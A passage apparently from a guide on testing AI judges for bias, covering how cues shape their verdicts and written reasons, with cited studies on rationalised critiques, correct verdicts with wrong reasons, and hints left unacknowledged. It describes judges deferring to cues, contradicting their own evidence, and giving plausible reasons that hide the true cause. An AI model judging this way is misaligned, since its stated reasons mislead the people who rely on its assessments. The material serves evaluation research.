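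Checking whether the reasons agree with the verdict doesn't help either. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two judges mark medical and scientific answers, with the critique either before or after the verdict. In seven of eight settings, the critique and verdict agreed more often when the critique came second. A judge can write a critique to fit a verdict it has already given, so close agreement doesn't show that the reasons produced the verdict.

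### Three patterns in the explanations

A cue can affect a judge's reasons in three ways. The table shows how each might look if the judge wrongly approves the `largest` function.

| Pattern | Possible explanation | What a reader can notice |
|---|---|---|
| The judge cites the cue | "An expert wrote this, so it should handle all lists. Correct." | The cue itself |
| The reasons are sound but the verdict contradicts them | "It returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. Correct." | A wrong verdict, but not its cause |
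| The cue distorts the reasons without appearing in them | "Starting from 0 is a sensible default. Correct." | At most a doubtful claim |

A judge's written reasons reveal bias most clearly when they cite the cue behind it. In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), o3 and o3-mini both correctly preferred the same set of advertisements, which had to stay within 100 characters, so the two judges would be rated equal on accuracy alone. But o3 gave the lengths as a reason, while o3-mini cited the emojis and a heading with the words "Under 100 Characters".

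Judges can often reach the correct verdict for the wrong reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) measured how many of a judge's correct verdicts rested on reasons that missed the real difference between the answers. On one benchmark, the share was 15.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 37.9% for GPT-OSS-120B. Gemini 3 Pro's share was 5.6%, but the comparison isn't fair because Gemini also wrote the reference reasons and did the checking. Two other judges had similar accuracy, at 74.7% and 74.1%, but 59.0% of the first judge's correct verdicts rested on wrong reasons, compared with 40.0% of the second's. A model trained on rewards from the first judge got worse, while one trained on rewards from the second improved. One pair of judges can't establish the cause, but the result suggests that reading a judge's reasons can catch problems that measuring its accuracy misses.

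The second pattern appeared in the code-judging case, where the judge noted the wrong output in brackets and approved the program anyway. A reader or a second model can catch this by comparing the reasons with the verdict, but the contradiction doesn't show whether a cue caused it. In one case from *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro graded a student's exam answer with no cue added. It noticed that the student had not proved the general case and had added up a series wrongly, yet it gave 10 points out of 14 where the expert gave 5. That is ordinary leniency, and distinguishing it from bias requires removing the suspected cue and grading again.

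The patterns can overlap. One tool-using judge confirmed all 200 records and then deferred to an expert's note. It both cited the cue and contradicted its own evidence, which makes it one of the easiest cases to spot.

Distorted reasons are the hardest to catch. If the judge misstates what a program prints, a careful reader can find the mistake by tracing the code, but can't tell what caused it. The explanations for the loan decisions contain no mistake to find. A high debt ratio can justify rejecting an applicant, and good credit can justify overlooking that ratio. Each explanation is reasonable by itself, so the bias is visible only when the two are compared.

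### Using the reasons after a paired test

The paired test can detect the effect of all three patterns because it compares verdicts rather than explanations. When a verdict changes, the tester can then read the cued and uncued explanations together and look for a fact that is treated as minor in one and decisive in the other. The pattern also suggests which remedy to try first: a warning if the judge openly defers to the cue, a fixed rule if it finds the fault but approves anyway, and removing the cue if its standard changes with the cue.

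Explanations also vary by chance, so the tester should compare several explanations from the uncued prompt as well. Repeating the cued prompt can lead the model to mention a cue it previously left out. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiment with the professor's hint, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. The other two models' chances stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or formatting.

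Checking thousands of explanations requires another model, which makes its own mistakes. The detector that Arcuschin and colleagues used agreed with people on 84 of 100 samples. Zaman and Srivastava's detector did much worse, since only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real and it found only 31% of the real ones. A tester should therefore check a sample by hand before relying on an automated acknowledgement rate.

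Developers can also train judges to give better reasons. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on correct verdicts alone, the share of its correct verdicts with wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding it only when the reasons also matched the reference lowered the share to 29.2%, with slightly higher accuracy. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) improved both verdicts and reasons by training on the quality of the justification, without reference explanations. A judge trained this way may rely less on cues, or it may have learned to write more convincing reasons for the same verdicts. Testers can find out by running the same items with and without the cues, before and after training.
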